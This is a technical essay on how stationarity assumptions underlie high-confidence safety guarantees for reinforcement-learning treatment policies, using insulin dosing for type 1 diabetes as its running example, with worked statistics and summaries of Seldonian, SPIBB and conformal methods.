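# Stationarity Assumptions and High-Confidence Safety Guarantees in Automated Healthcare

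## Treatment policies, stationarity and the ways patients change

In automated healthcare, a treatment policy is a rule that gives the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, for every state a patient may be in. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, derives such rules from trial and error or from records of what doctors did and what happened next. Researchers have applied it to type 1 diabetes, sepsis and HIV. Because a poor policy can injure people, some of the algorithms come with a high-confidence guarantee. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ and under stated assumptions, harm will not exceed a set limit or performance will not fall below a set level. For example, the guarantee might be that a new insulin plan does no worse than the doctor's.

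One of those assumptions is usually stationarity, which means that the same treatment in the same state has the same distribution of consequences at all times. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, Chandak (2022) observes that this assumption is so basic to current methods that authors often don't mention it, and asks what happens to a patient when it is false.

### Insulin dosing as a decision process

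People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to inject it. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too large a dose can push it dangerously low within hours. A dose must be chosen several times a day, and each one affects the patient's condition when the next is chosen.

The *state* is the patient information relevant to the decision, here the current glucose level, the size of the coming meal and the insulin still active from earlier injections. The *action* is the dose. The *transition* is the patient's move to a new state after the dose, and it is partly random. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, for example zero while glucose is in the healthy range and a penalty that grows with the distance outside it. An *episode* is one complete run of decisions and outcomes, here a day.

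Together these parts make up a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), an initial-state distribution d₀, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of dose a in state s. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the performance of a policy is its expected return:

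J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

"Markov" means that, given the present state and the dose, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. This assumption is milder than it looks, because an analyst can add measurements from several past decision points to the state until it holds, as *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) points out. A glucose sensor's reading can differ from the true glucose level, so a *partially observable* Markov decision process adds an observation function, which gives the probability of reading o when the true state is s.

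### Stationarity, formally

Let Pₜ and rₜ be the transition probabilities and the expected reward at time t. The process is stationary if, for every time t and every s, a and s′,

Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) and rₜ(s, a) = r(s, a).

Li and colleagues write the condition on transitions as Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Aₜ, εₜ), where εₜ is fresh random noise and F is the same function at all times. Two days with the same glucose, meal and dose may end differently because the noise differs, but the probability of each outcome is the same in March as in November.

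Stationarity requires the rules of the process to stay fixed, but the readings can still change. Glucose can rise after breakfast and fall again without violating it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with obstacles that move one cell at every step. No shift occurs until that rule changes, for instance to two cells per step. A process can also have the Markov property without being stationary. An ageing patient's next glucose level may depend only on the present state and dose every day, while the form of that dependence drifts from year to year.

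Each episode is one day, and Mᵢ is the decision process on day i. Stationarity means that all the Mᵢ are the same process.

### Why the assumption is made

Stationarity lets an analyst pool past data. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning under change, describes episodic problems as those that break up into windows of time, all drawn from one stationary distribution. If each day is one such window, its return is a sample whose expectation is J(π), and a hundred days under the same policy give a hundred samples. If the samples are independent, their average approaches J(π), with four times as many days halving the typical error, and standard statistics puts a confidence limit around it. If the patient's response drifts, the returns on day 1 and day 100 are samples of different quantities, and the average describes only how well the policy did over that past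 period.

Even without drift, consecutive days of diabetes treatment are not independent draws because, as Chandak notes, the insulin of one day affects the glucose of the next. Pooling could also be justified by assuming that the process, run under one policy, settles into stable long-run frequencies of states. Ageing rules that out as well, since the body keeps changing. Ageing is the more serious problem. Dependence between days may fade as they lie further apart, in which case a longer record helps, but a longer record adds no new data from an earlier age. The same holds for whole populations. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* that public health has a single long history, and that nobody can go back and sample another.

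Stationarity also makes a fixed policy optimal. For treatment that goes on without a set end, some rule that looks only at the present state does at least as well as any rule that also consults the date or the patient's whole history. The reason shows in the Bellman optimality equation. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return that can follow dose a in state s. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

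where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next doses a′. No date appears on either side. The best dose in state s is the one with the largest Q, so two identical states call for the same dose whenever they occur. Once P or r depends on t, Q may depend on it too, and the right answer to one and the same glucose reading might be six units this year and eight the next. Adding the date to the state restores stationarity on paper, at the price that no state ever recurs.

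*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's performance in a future episode may lie anywhere between the best and worst possible outcomes, whatever the past data look like. Without stationarity, a guarantee for changing patients must therefore assume that something else stays constant, such as the shape of a trend, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

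### Patients, populations and hospitals

Stationarity can fail within a single patient. Chandak gives the example of age, which always increases and brings changes in physiology and behaviour. The rate at which the body absorbs glucose may drift to values not seen earlier in the patient's record. In the notation above, P itself changes, so a dosing rule based on last year's data is fitted to a physiology that has since changed.

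A clinic's patient population can change even if each patient responds to treatment as before. If the clinic begins to receive more severe cases, for example, the initial-state distribution d₀ shifts but P does not. Li and colleagues treat this as harmless for the choice of treatment, which is correct in their setting because d₀ does not appear in the Bellman equation, so the best dose in each state stays the same. But a guarantee usually compares averages over patients, and those depend on d₀. Suppose, for illustration, that a new plan gains 2 points of return over the doctor's plan in mild cases and loses 3 in severe ones. With 80% mild cases, the new plan is ahead by 1 point on average. With half mild and half severe, it is behind by 0.5, and the claim that it is no worse than the doctor's plan becomes false even though no patient's response has changed. The 2020 paper on safe policy improvement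 rules out this kind of shift by holding the starting distribution fixed while transitions and rewards change. The 2023 paper on off-policy evaluation lets all three vary.

A change in the mix of patients leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the state records whatever distinguishes the patients. For example, one unit of insulin might lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in sensitive patients and by 20 in resistant ones, while the records omit sensitivity. In a clinic with equal numbers of both, a unit lowers glucose by 35 on average; when four patients in five are resistant, the average is 26. The response to insulin appears to have weakened, although no individual patient responds differently. Li and colleagues give a similar example from public health. Strict lockdowns worked well early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is natural to ease them once a large proportion of people has had an effective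 vaccine. If the policy's state omitted vaccination, the rise in vaccination would look like a change in the effect of lockdowns.

The remaining level is clinical practice and record-keeping, which change over the years a hospital spends gathering its data. If nurses begin to check patients more often after an injection, the same recorded dose comes with different care, and the transition probabilities in the records change. By contrast, if doctors come to prefer different doses, this changes how often each action occurs in the data but not its consequences, so, like a change of mix, it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

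The way a patient's state is recorded can change while the treatment and the patients stay the same. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which every observation equals the true state plus an unknown offset, o = s + b, where b is constant within an episode but changes in the next. The paper mentions sensors that deviate until their next scheduled recalibration. A glucose sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too high would fit this description. The patient's response to insulin would be unchanged, but the policy would dose insulin for a glucose level 30 mg/dL above the true one. A single reading cannot reveal the error, because infinitely many combinations of state and offset could produce the same reading.

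Such a fault may even hide a change in the patients. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, even though both the starting position and the camera have changed. Similarly, a hospital could miss a rise in its arriving patients' glucose if a new instrument began to read low at the same time. None of the selected studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism.

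These medical examples give reasons to think that change is possible or likely, but how fast and how much a given population or hospital changes has to be measured for each disease.

### Passive, active and hybrid change

Knowing which part of the process changes leaves open what drives the change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats the two questions separately, under the names *scope* and *driver*, and its terms for the driver have become common. Chandak gives them a compact form. Let Hᵢ be the full record of states, doses and rewards on day i, and consider the probability

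Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ = m′ | Mᵢ = m, Hᵢ = h),

that is, the chance that tomorrow's decision process is m′ when today's is m and today's events were h. Change is *passive* if this probability is the same for every h: whatever doses the patient took, tomorrow's process has the same odds. Change is *active* if the probability depends on h because past treatment alters later responses. In *hybrid* change both influences are at work.

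Ageing is a passive change, at least insofar as insulin doses do not hasten it. Li and colleagues give a good example of active change from a study that sent activity prompts to medical interns' phones. The longer people receive prompts, the more they may get used to them or feel burdened, and the effect of a suggestion may turn from positive to negative. Automated healthcare over decades is the standard example of hybrid change, because facilities develop for external reasons while public health changes with the treatments that earlier policies made available.

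Change is active only when today's doses alter the transition function itself, so that the same dose in the same state has different outcome probabilities later. This is easy to confuse with a drug's ordinary effect, such as lowering glucose the same afternoon, which is part of the transition function even in a stationary process. Under passive change, patients' responses drift in the same way whichever policy the clinic follows, so an analyst can extrapolate the drift into the future. If the change is active, the old policy partly caused the drift in the old data, and a new policy would have produced a different drift.

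*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, classifies change by its timing, as well as by which component changes and what evidence lets an agent notice. Two assumptions about timing are especially common. One is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity f can change by requiring a constant C such that |f(t) − f(t′)| < C|t − t′| for any two distinct times t and t′. Ageing plausibly satisfies this. The other is piecewise stationarity, in which the process stays constant between sudden jumps, such as might occur when a hospital replaces its sensors overnight. A method that assumes Lipschitz continuity can fail when the process jumps.

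### Changed patients and changed policies

In offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of old records, the much-discussed term "distribution shift" mostly refers to the effects of changing the treatment policy, not to changes in the patients. The records show what happened under the doctors' policy, and the aim is to learn a different one. A new policy therefore gives doses that the doctors rarely gave and brings patients into states that the records hardly cover. Levine and colleagues call this the fundamental challenge of the field, and it arises even if patients never change.

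They illustrate the damage with a result from imitation learning. A learner is given the correct action for every state in the data and then errs with probability ε on similar states. Over H decisions, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes contains the term H²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where the error rate ε no longer applies and more mistakes follow. If the learner can instead collect new states under its own policy and is given the correct actions for them, the term is Hε. For an error rate of 1% and 24 hourly decisions, the two terms are 5.76 and 0.24.

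The two problems separate cleanly in the mathematics. The probability of a whole day's record is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probability for each dose, and the transition probability after each dose. Write β for the doctors' policy, π for the new one, and a prime for the future values of d₀ and P. The record's probability in the future under π, divided by its probability in the past under β, is then

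[d₀′(s₀) / d₀(s₀)] × ∏ [π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)] × ∏ [P′(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)].

Only the factor with π and β comes from the new policy, and an analyst who knows both policies can compute it. The factors with d₀ and P depend on how future patients will arrive and respond, which old records do not contain. An analyst who assumes stationarity and a constant mix of patients sets these two factors to 1.

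A common remedy for policy-caused shift is to keep the new policy close to the doctors'. In the extreme case, the doctor's insulin plan is left unchanged, so every ratio of π to β equals 1 and there is no distribution shift in the offline sense. But if each unit of insulin now lowers the patient's glucose half as much as it used to, the old plan will still leave it too high. *DARA* (2022) reports experiments in which offline methods that corrected for the mix of states and actions failed to learn a suitable policy when part of their data came from a process with different dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds and changed one component at a time. The ranking of the algorithms varied with the component, and none was best throughout. Grid worlds are very different from patients, but the result is enough to show that "robust to distribution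 shift" does not imply "safe when patients change".

A change in treatment policy and a change in how patients respond can look alike in a hospital's data. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a change in the dynamics alters how often each state occurs even when the policy stays the same, and that a change of policy generally alters those frequencies too. If a ward sees more episodes of low glucose after it adopts a new dosing rule, the rule may be bad, or the patients may have become more sensitive to insulin. The frequency of low readings isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so somebody has to compare what followed the same dose in the same state at different dates.

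## Insulin dosing with a guarantee that assumes no change

In 2015 the computer scientist Philip Thomas and several co-authors published two methods for learning from old data with a guarantee. They intended the methods for web advertising, where a bad policy loses clicks. *High-confidence off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy to compute a lower confidence limit on how well another would do. *High-confidence policy improvement* proposes a new policy and replaces the existing one, called the baseline, only if the new policy's lower limit is high enough. The user chooses a minimum expected return and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm adopts a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

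This protects only against a fall in the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise, but doctors often fear a different harm. An insulin rule can improve its average score by preventing many mildly high readings while causing a few dangerous lows. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) therefore let the user define harm separately from the objective. They called such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of the user's chosen harm below δ, and returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) is the final version, published in *Science* with more simulated patients and further definitions of harm. Both papers use insulin dosing as their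 medical example.

### Two dosing parameters and one simulated patient

Before a meal, a person with type 1 diabetes injects a *bolus*, a dose that counteracts the coming rise in glucose. In the experiment a simple calculator computes it:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

The carbohydrate ratio CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor CF is the number of mg/dL by which one unit should lower glucose. The target glucose is 108 mg/dL. With CR = 10 and CF = 12, someone at 180 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate gets 60/10 = 6 units for the meal and (180 − 108)/12 = 6 units for the correction, or 12 units in total. Lowering either parameter increases the dose.

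Doctors have to guess both values at first and usually correct them at follow-up visits every three to six months. An algorithm was meant to make these corrections from the patient's own records, which would help most where visits are rare. Thomas and colleagues let the doctor name a range for each value instead of a single number, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The dose in the example above then lies between 10.3 and 14.3 units. The baseline policy draws one pair of values at random from the two ranges each morning and uses it all day. The variation is necessary because a record in which CR and CF never change contains no information about other values.

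The patient was "adult#003" in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical tests of diabetes treatments. The simulated patient eats three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. A CR near 10 is close to ideal for this patient, but a CR of 8.5 causes frequent hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), so the doctor's range includes some harmful plans.

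The simulator records glucose every minute. A reading g below 108 mg/dL incurs a penalty of (g − 108)²/1623, and a reading equally far above 108 incurs half as much. The penalty is 0.89 at 70 mg/dL and 0.44 at 146 mg/dL. The return subtracts the average penalty over the day. The definition of harm uses a separate score, r₁, which keeps the penalty for low readings and ignores high ones.

### What the 95% refers to

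The constraint on a Seldonian algorithm is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the plan that the algorithm returns when it receives D. The function g measures harm, and a plan is acceptable if g is zero or less. In the diabetes experiment

g(θ) = E[r₁ under the doctor's ranges] − E[r₁ under plan θ].

Low glucose readings make r₁ more negative, so g is positive exactly when the new plan θ leads to more low glucose than the doctor's ranges do. The experiment used δ = 0.05.

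D is the only random quantity in the constraint. If a thousand identical patients each kept a record, the records would differ by chance, and the algorithm may return a harmful plan for at most fifty of them. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable because the doctor's ranges then stay in force, so the 95% does not apply to the changed plans alone. If the algorithm changed the plan for only a hundred of the thousand patients and half of those changes did harm, the constraint would still hold. The constraint also limits only the average over days, so a plan that satisfies it can still produce a very bad night.

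The function g assigns each plan a single number that doesn't depend on the date. This assumes that comparing the plan with the doctor's ranges would give the same result every day.

### Reweighting recorded days

*Importance sampling* uses days recorded under the doctor's policy β to estimate how well a new policy π would have done. It multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight, the product of the ratios π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ) over the episode's decisions.

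Suppose the doctor gives 6 units on 80% of days and 8 units on 20%, and the new policy would give each on half the days. A 6-unit day gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an 8-unit day gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 70% of the 6-unit days and 90% of the 8-unit days go well, a hundred recorded days give an estimate of (80 × 0.7 × 0.625 + 20 × 0.9 × 2.5)/100 = 0.80, which is the success rate the new policy would have had. The estimate is unbiased as long as the doctor sometimes gives every dose the new policy might give.

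The drawback is that the variance of the weights grows with the number of decisions in an episode. The largest weight is 2.5 with one decision, about 16 (2.5³) with three, and about 230 million with the 21 meals of a week. The variance rises from 0.56 to 2.8 and then to nearly 12,000. With 21 decisions, almost all episodes would contribute very little to the estimate, which would depend on whether the record happened to include one of the rare episodes with a large weight. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes this growth with episode length as exponential.

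The diabetes experiment avoids most of the problem because the only random step each day is the draw of CR and CF, after which the formula fixes every dose. Each new plan, like the doctor's, is a pair of ranges, but it covers only a quarter of the area. A draw inside the smaller area is four times as likely under the new plan, and a draw outside it is impossible, so each day's weight is either 4 or 0. The algorithm drops the days with weight 0 and divides the remaining weights by 4, which leaves a plain average over the days whose draw fell inside the new plan's ranges, about 45 out of 180.

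If each episode lasted a week and the system made a new draw every morning, the largest weight would be 4⁷ = 16,384, and only one week in 16,384 would have all seven draws inside the smaller ranges. If the system kept one draw for the whole week, the largest weight would stay at 4, but 180 days would provide only 25 complete episodes.

Short episodes also have a drawback, because one day's insulin still affects the next day's glucose and the analysis attributes that effect to the next day's plan. The calculator also ignores insulin still active from earlier injections. Thomas and colleagues note that a clinical version would have to consider it.

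They reduced the remaining variance with a *control variate*. They used a second, slightly wrong model of the patient to predict each day's outcome, and based the estimate on the difference between the prediction and the result. An error in the model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Doses based on the model they chose would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

### Choosing a plan and testing it

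An algorithm that picks the best-looking of many plans tends to pick one that was lucky in the data. Suppose 27 plans are all slightly harmful, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the errors were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one plan passed.

A common remedy is to split the data. The Seldonian regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, which predicts students' grades from exam scores, uses 20% of the data to find one candidate that is likely to pass and the other 80% to test it. The test data had no influence on the choice, so a single test at level δ is enough. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. It doesn't try another candidate on the same test data, because the test results would then influence the choice. The 2015 algorithm for policy improvement splits its data the same way.

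The diabetes algorithm tests a fixed list of 27 plans on the whole record instead of splitting it. A tiling scheme makes the list before the algorithm sees any data. The algorithm computes an upper confidence limit for r₁ under the doctor's ranges and a lower limit for each of the 27 plans. Each of these 28 limits may fail with probability only δ/28, so by the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. A plan is safe if its lower limit is at least as high as the doctor's upper limit. The algorithm returns the safe plan with the highest estimated return, or No Solution Found if no plan is safe.

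This uses every day of data for every test, but it works only when the list of plans is short. With ten thousand plans, each test would have to be far stricter, and splitting the data would probably be better.

### How wide the margins are

Each confidence limit is an average minus or plus a margin. For m independent outcomes that lie between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

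With 180 days and δ = 0.05, it is 0.09 if weighted outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the weights stretch the outcomes to a range from 0 to 10, it is 0.91. Student's t-test uses the standard deviation s of the sample instead of the range:

(s / √m) × t,

where t is the 95% point of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, here 1.65. For s = 0.2 the margin is 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality would need almost seven years of daily data to get from 0.09 to the same figure.

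The diabetes algorithm has to pass stricter tests than this example. With 45 usable days per plan and a failure probability of δ/28, the t-test margin for s = 0.2 is also about 0.09.

With 180 days of data from this patient, even a plan that eliminated low glucose could not have passed a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. Glucose cannot fall below zero, so the worst possible value of r₁ is −108²/1623, or about −7.2, and the margin over that range is 0.66. The doctor's ranges have an expected return of −0.1116, including penalties for high readings, so the average penalty for low glucose is at most 0.11. Shrinking the margin to that size would take about 17 years of daily records, or 68 years if only a quarter of the days count for each plan. Exact inequalities that take the observed spread into account would shorten this, but weaker statistical assumptions still require a longer record,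 which makes it less plausible that the patient stayed the same throughout.

The t-test is practical because it gives up certainty about δ. Its limits are exact only if the average is normally distributed, which for most data becomes approximately true as the sample grows. Relying on this approximation is dangerous when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a plan's only harm is a 1% chance of a severe low each day. There is a 64% chance that none occurs in 45 days. The sample's average harm and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test puts the margin at zero and the plan looks perfectly safe. Hoeffding's inequality, with harm scored from 0 to 1, would still allow for a severe low on up to 18% of days.

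Simão and colleagues object to the normality assumption for the same reason, calling it false when there are few recorded episodes. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the point by calling an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions", as the diabetes algorithm does. The assumption is probably less harmful here because the score r₁ is nonzero on every day with any reading under 108, not only during rare disasters.

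In a synthetic regression problem, the preprint's version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 1,500, and its error rate also stayed below δ.

### Results in simulation

Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm 200 times on new simulated records from adult#003, for record lengths from five days to a year. They compared it with a standard algorithm that works the same way but has no constraint. The standard algorithm estimates the return of all 27 plans and picks the plan with the highest estimate.

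The Seldonian algorithm never returned a plan that increased the penalty for low glucose. With no failures in 200 trials at a given record length, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%. Without the control variate, the algorithm failed in some trials, but in far fewer than 5%. Under the doctor's ranges, the patient spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, about 15 minutes a day. The new plans reduced this time in every trial, though average glucose rose slightly.

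The standard algorithm often returned plans with more low glucose, even though its objective penalised low readings twice as heavily as high ones. Most of these failures came from short records. With roughly 75 days of data, its failure rate had already fallen to about 5%.

The guarantee added little delay. The Seldonian algorithm returned its first new plans after about a month of data and returned them frequently from about 75 days, roughly when the standard algorithm became safe. With about 180 days of data, it found a new plan in every trial. In the preprint, it needed somewhat more data, three to six months, to give useful results. Either figure fits the usual interval between doctor's visits.

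For this patient, the constraint mainly prevented hasty changes. It mattered more in another experiment, with 32 trials, where avoiding harm conflicted with the objective. The constraint was on time spent above 180 mg/dL, and each of the 27 plans either increased that time or lowered the expected return. The Seldonian algorithm returned No Solution Found in all trials. The standard algorithm continued to choose plans with more high glucose even after a year of data, because those plans scored better on its objective and more data only made the estimates of those scores more certain.

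The algorithm's failure rate also stayed well below 5% for all ten adults in the simulator under each of four definitions of harm. When the doctor's initial ranges were much worse (20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF), the algorithm found plans that reduced both high and low glucose.

None of these experiments tests whether patients stay the same. The meals vary from day to day, but the new plan is always judged on further days from the same simulated person who produced the data. When the *Science* paper appeared, Stanford University's *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

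### Where stationarity enters

In the published pseudocode, the algorithm assumes that the sum of the weighted returns is normally distributed and that the returns are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). The assumption of identical distribution requires stationarity, but most of the argument works without that assumption, as the proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows.

Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the outcomes of m days, independent and between 0 and b, and let μᵢ be the expected outcome on day i. The μᵢ may all be different. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and independence give

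Pr(Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ) ≥ mt) ≤ e^(−smt) × ∏ E[e^(s(Xᵢ − μᵢ))].

Each factor in the product is at most e^(s²b²/8), because Xᵢ lies in an interval of length b. With s = 4t/b², the right-hand side becomes e^(−2mt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin above. The proof uses independence to write the expectation of a product as a product of expectations, and it uses the limits on Xᵢ to bound each factor. It does not require the days to have the same mean.

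Importance sampling also works one day at a time. On day i the patient's physiology is the same whichever plan the system draws, so it cancels from the ratio of probabilities. The weighted outcome of day i has the expectation Jᵢ(π), the performance that the new plan π would have had on that day. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

(J₁(π) + … + Jₘ(π)) / m ≥ estimate − margin,

even if the patient's response drifted throughout, provided that earlier doses did not cause the drift. This is a valid statement about the average over the past record. The t-test behaves similarly, apart from its approximation. Drift in the means makes the sample's standard deviation larger, which widens the margin if anything.

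The patient needs a statement about tomorrow, and the guarantee gets there by one further step:

Jₘ₊₁(π) = (J₁(π) + … + Jₘ(π)) / m.

The equation holds under stationarity because all the terms are then equal. Without stationarity, it could hold only by chance, and a larger m does not help. If the expected score of a plan fell evenly from 0.90 to 0.60 over 180 days, a correct lower limit of 0.66 for the past average would be too high for the next day's expected score.

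The diabetes constraint compares the new plan with the doctor's ranges, so it can still hold after some kinds of change, as long as the difference between the two carries over. If the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin, both will cause more lows. A plan that gives less insulin than the doctor's ranges would probably still cause fewer lows, whatever the patient's sensitivity. The rise in average glucose suggests that many of the plans in the experiment gave less insulin. Such a plan could still lose its advantage in expected return if the patient becomes resistant to insulin, because smaller doses would then be a mistake.

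Thomas and colleagues also describe a variant with an absolute limit, for example that an undesirable outcome may occur on at most 5% of days. A change in the patient can break this guarantee even if the new plan remains better than the old one. A doctor who wants protection against a patient's deterioration would need the absolute limit, even though drift is more likely to break it.

### Other designs with the same assumption

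*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), which Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids importance weights. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the data and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. Where a state and action occur together fewer than N times, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere it chooses whatever works best in the estimated model. For insulin, the algorithm might change the dose at common glucose levels and keep the doctor's rule at rare ones.

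Simão and colleagues state the guarantee as

Pr(J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is an allowance for how much worse than the baseline β the new policy π may be. The main term in ζ is

(4Vₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)),

with |S| states, |A| actions and a largest possible return of Vₘₐₓ. From this the formula subtracts the improvement that the estimated model predicts. The dependence on the length of the episode is only linear, a large advantage over importance sampling for long treatments. But the numbers are still discouraging. For ten glucose states, five doses, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and N = 100, the term is more than 21 times Vₘₐₓ, so the guarantee permits any result at all. To reduce it to a tenth of Vₘₐₓ would take over four and a half million records for each state and dose. SPIBB did very well in benchmark tests on randomly generated decision processes, where it and a softer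 variant were the most reliable methods, but this is evidence for the rule of copying the baseline and not for the size of the bound.

SPIBB relies on stationarity earlier than the diabetes algorithm does. Its theory assumes one true decision process, which it estimates by pooling counts from all dates. Suppose a clinic mostly gave 6 units in the first year and 8 units in the second, and its patients became less sensitive to insulin in between. The estimated effect of 6 units then mostly reflects the first year, and the estimated effect of 8 units mostly reflects the second. The model as a whole describes neither year, and the comparison of doses is partly a comparison of years. SPIBB's result may therefore be wrong even for the past average, which Hoeffding's inequality with a daily random draw does get right.

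The original SPIBB also requires the baseline policy as an input, but hospital records contain only the doctors' actions, not the policy that produced them. Simão and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate the baseline from the frequency of each action in each state, though the guarantee then has a larger allowance and a larger failure probability. Their proof assumes that the recorded episodes are independent samples from one distribution, so it also assumes that the doctors' habits don't change while the data are collected.

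*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., ICML 2026) makes the assumption explicit. The method starts from a safe policy and an optimised policy whose safety is unknown, and limits how much more likely any action may become than it is under the safe policy. With a limit of 2, for example, an action that the safe policy takes 10% of the time may occur at most 20% of the time. A limit close to zero practically restores the safe policy, and a very high one leaves the optimised policy unrestricted.

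The method chooses the limit from data collected under the safe policy. For each possible limit, it uses importance weights to estimate the expected loss, such as the rate of constraint violations. It starts at the safe end and moves towards the optimised policy only as long as every limit on the way satisfies the user's tolerance α, with an extra allowance for the unseen next case. Choosing the highest limit that looks safe would again favour limits whose estimated loss was low by chance. At deployment, the method needs no retraining. It proposes actions and rejects some at random so that the remaining ones have the right probabilities.

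Unlike the Seldonian guarantee, the resulting guarantee keeps the expected loss at or below α only on average over the data sets that might have been used for calibration. Some data sets may therefore lead to a policy with a loss well above α if others offset it, and no δ limits how often this happens. Prinster and colleagues tested the calibration method on medical question answering, where it limited the share of false claims, and tested the policy control method on active learning and the design of biological molecules. They did not test either method on dosing or any other treatment decision.

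The paper's argument depends on the change of policy being the only difference between past and future data. Its first footnote adds the condition "If we assume the environment is stationary." In a clinic, that assumption would have to cover both the mix of arriving patients and how they respond to treatment.

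## Insulin dosing when the patient's sensitivity drifts

The simulated patient in Thomas and colleagues' experiment responds to insulin the same way every day. Real patients' responses vary, and *closed-loop* insulin delivery has made it possible to measure how much. In a closed-loop system, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. As long as glucose stays near its target, the amount of insulin the pump delivers is a fair measure of how much the body needed.

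### How much one person's needs vary

In *Variability of insulin requirements over 12-weeks of closed-loop insulin delivery*, Ruan, Thabit and colleagues analysed the home use of a closed-loop system by 32 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each person's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 17% for the insulin of a whole day, 22% for the daytime and 31% for the night. Some nights required half the patient's preset amount, and others required three times the preset amount. Evening meals, exercise, stress, illness and the menstrual cycle may contribute, but the study had no meal or activity records to separate their effects. According to the review *Coming of age*, needs can range from a third to three times the planned amount even without illness.

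*Young children have higher variability of insulin requirements* compared age groups among 114 users of closed-loop systems and found that the coefficient of variation was 10.7 percentage points higher in young children than in adults at night and 6.4 points higher by day. Variability is much higher over shorter intervals. *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* found that the hour-to-hour coefficient of variation exceeded 63% in each of 55 adults.

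A patient's insulin needs can vary without violating stationarity as long as the distribution of those needs stays the same, but that distribution shifts during illness and as diabetes progresses.

Woldaregay, Launonen and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Detecting Infection Incidence in People With Type 1 Diabetes*, studied ten patient-years of detailed records from three well-informed volunteers. In weeks with a cold or influenza, the volunteers injected 42% more mealtime insulin than in the week before and ate 19% less carbohydrate. These changes would normally lower glucose, yet their average glucose was 6.1% higher. The sample is very small, but insulin needs also rose in a larger group with a more serious illness. *COVID-19 Pneumonia and Increased Insulin Requirement in Known Diabetic Patients* followed 75 hospital patients whose needs rose to between 1.5 and 2.5 times their usual level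 within a day of admission. Illness can also reduce the need for insulin. *A Nutritional Approach to Optimizing Pump Therapy in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* advises pump users to raise their background insulin by about 10–50% during a fever, but to cut it by 20–50% during a stomach illness with vomiting.

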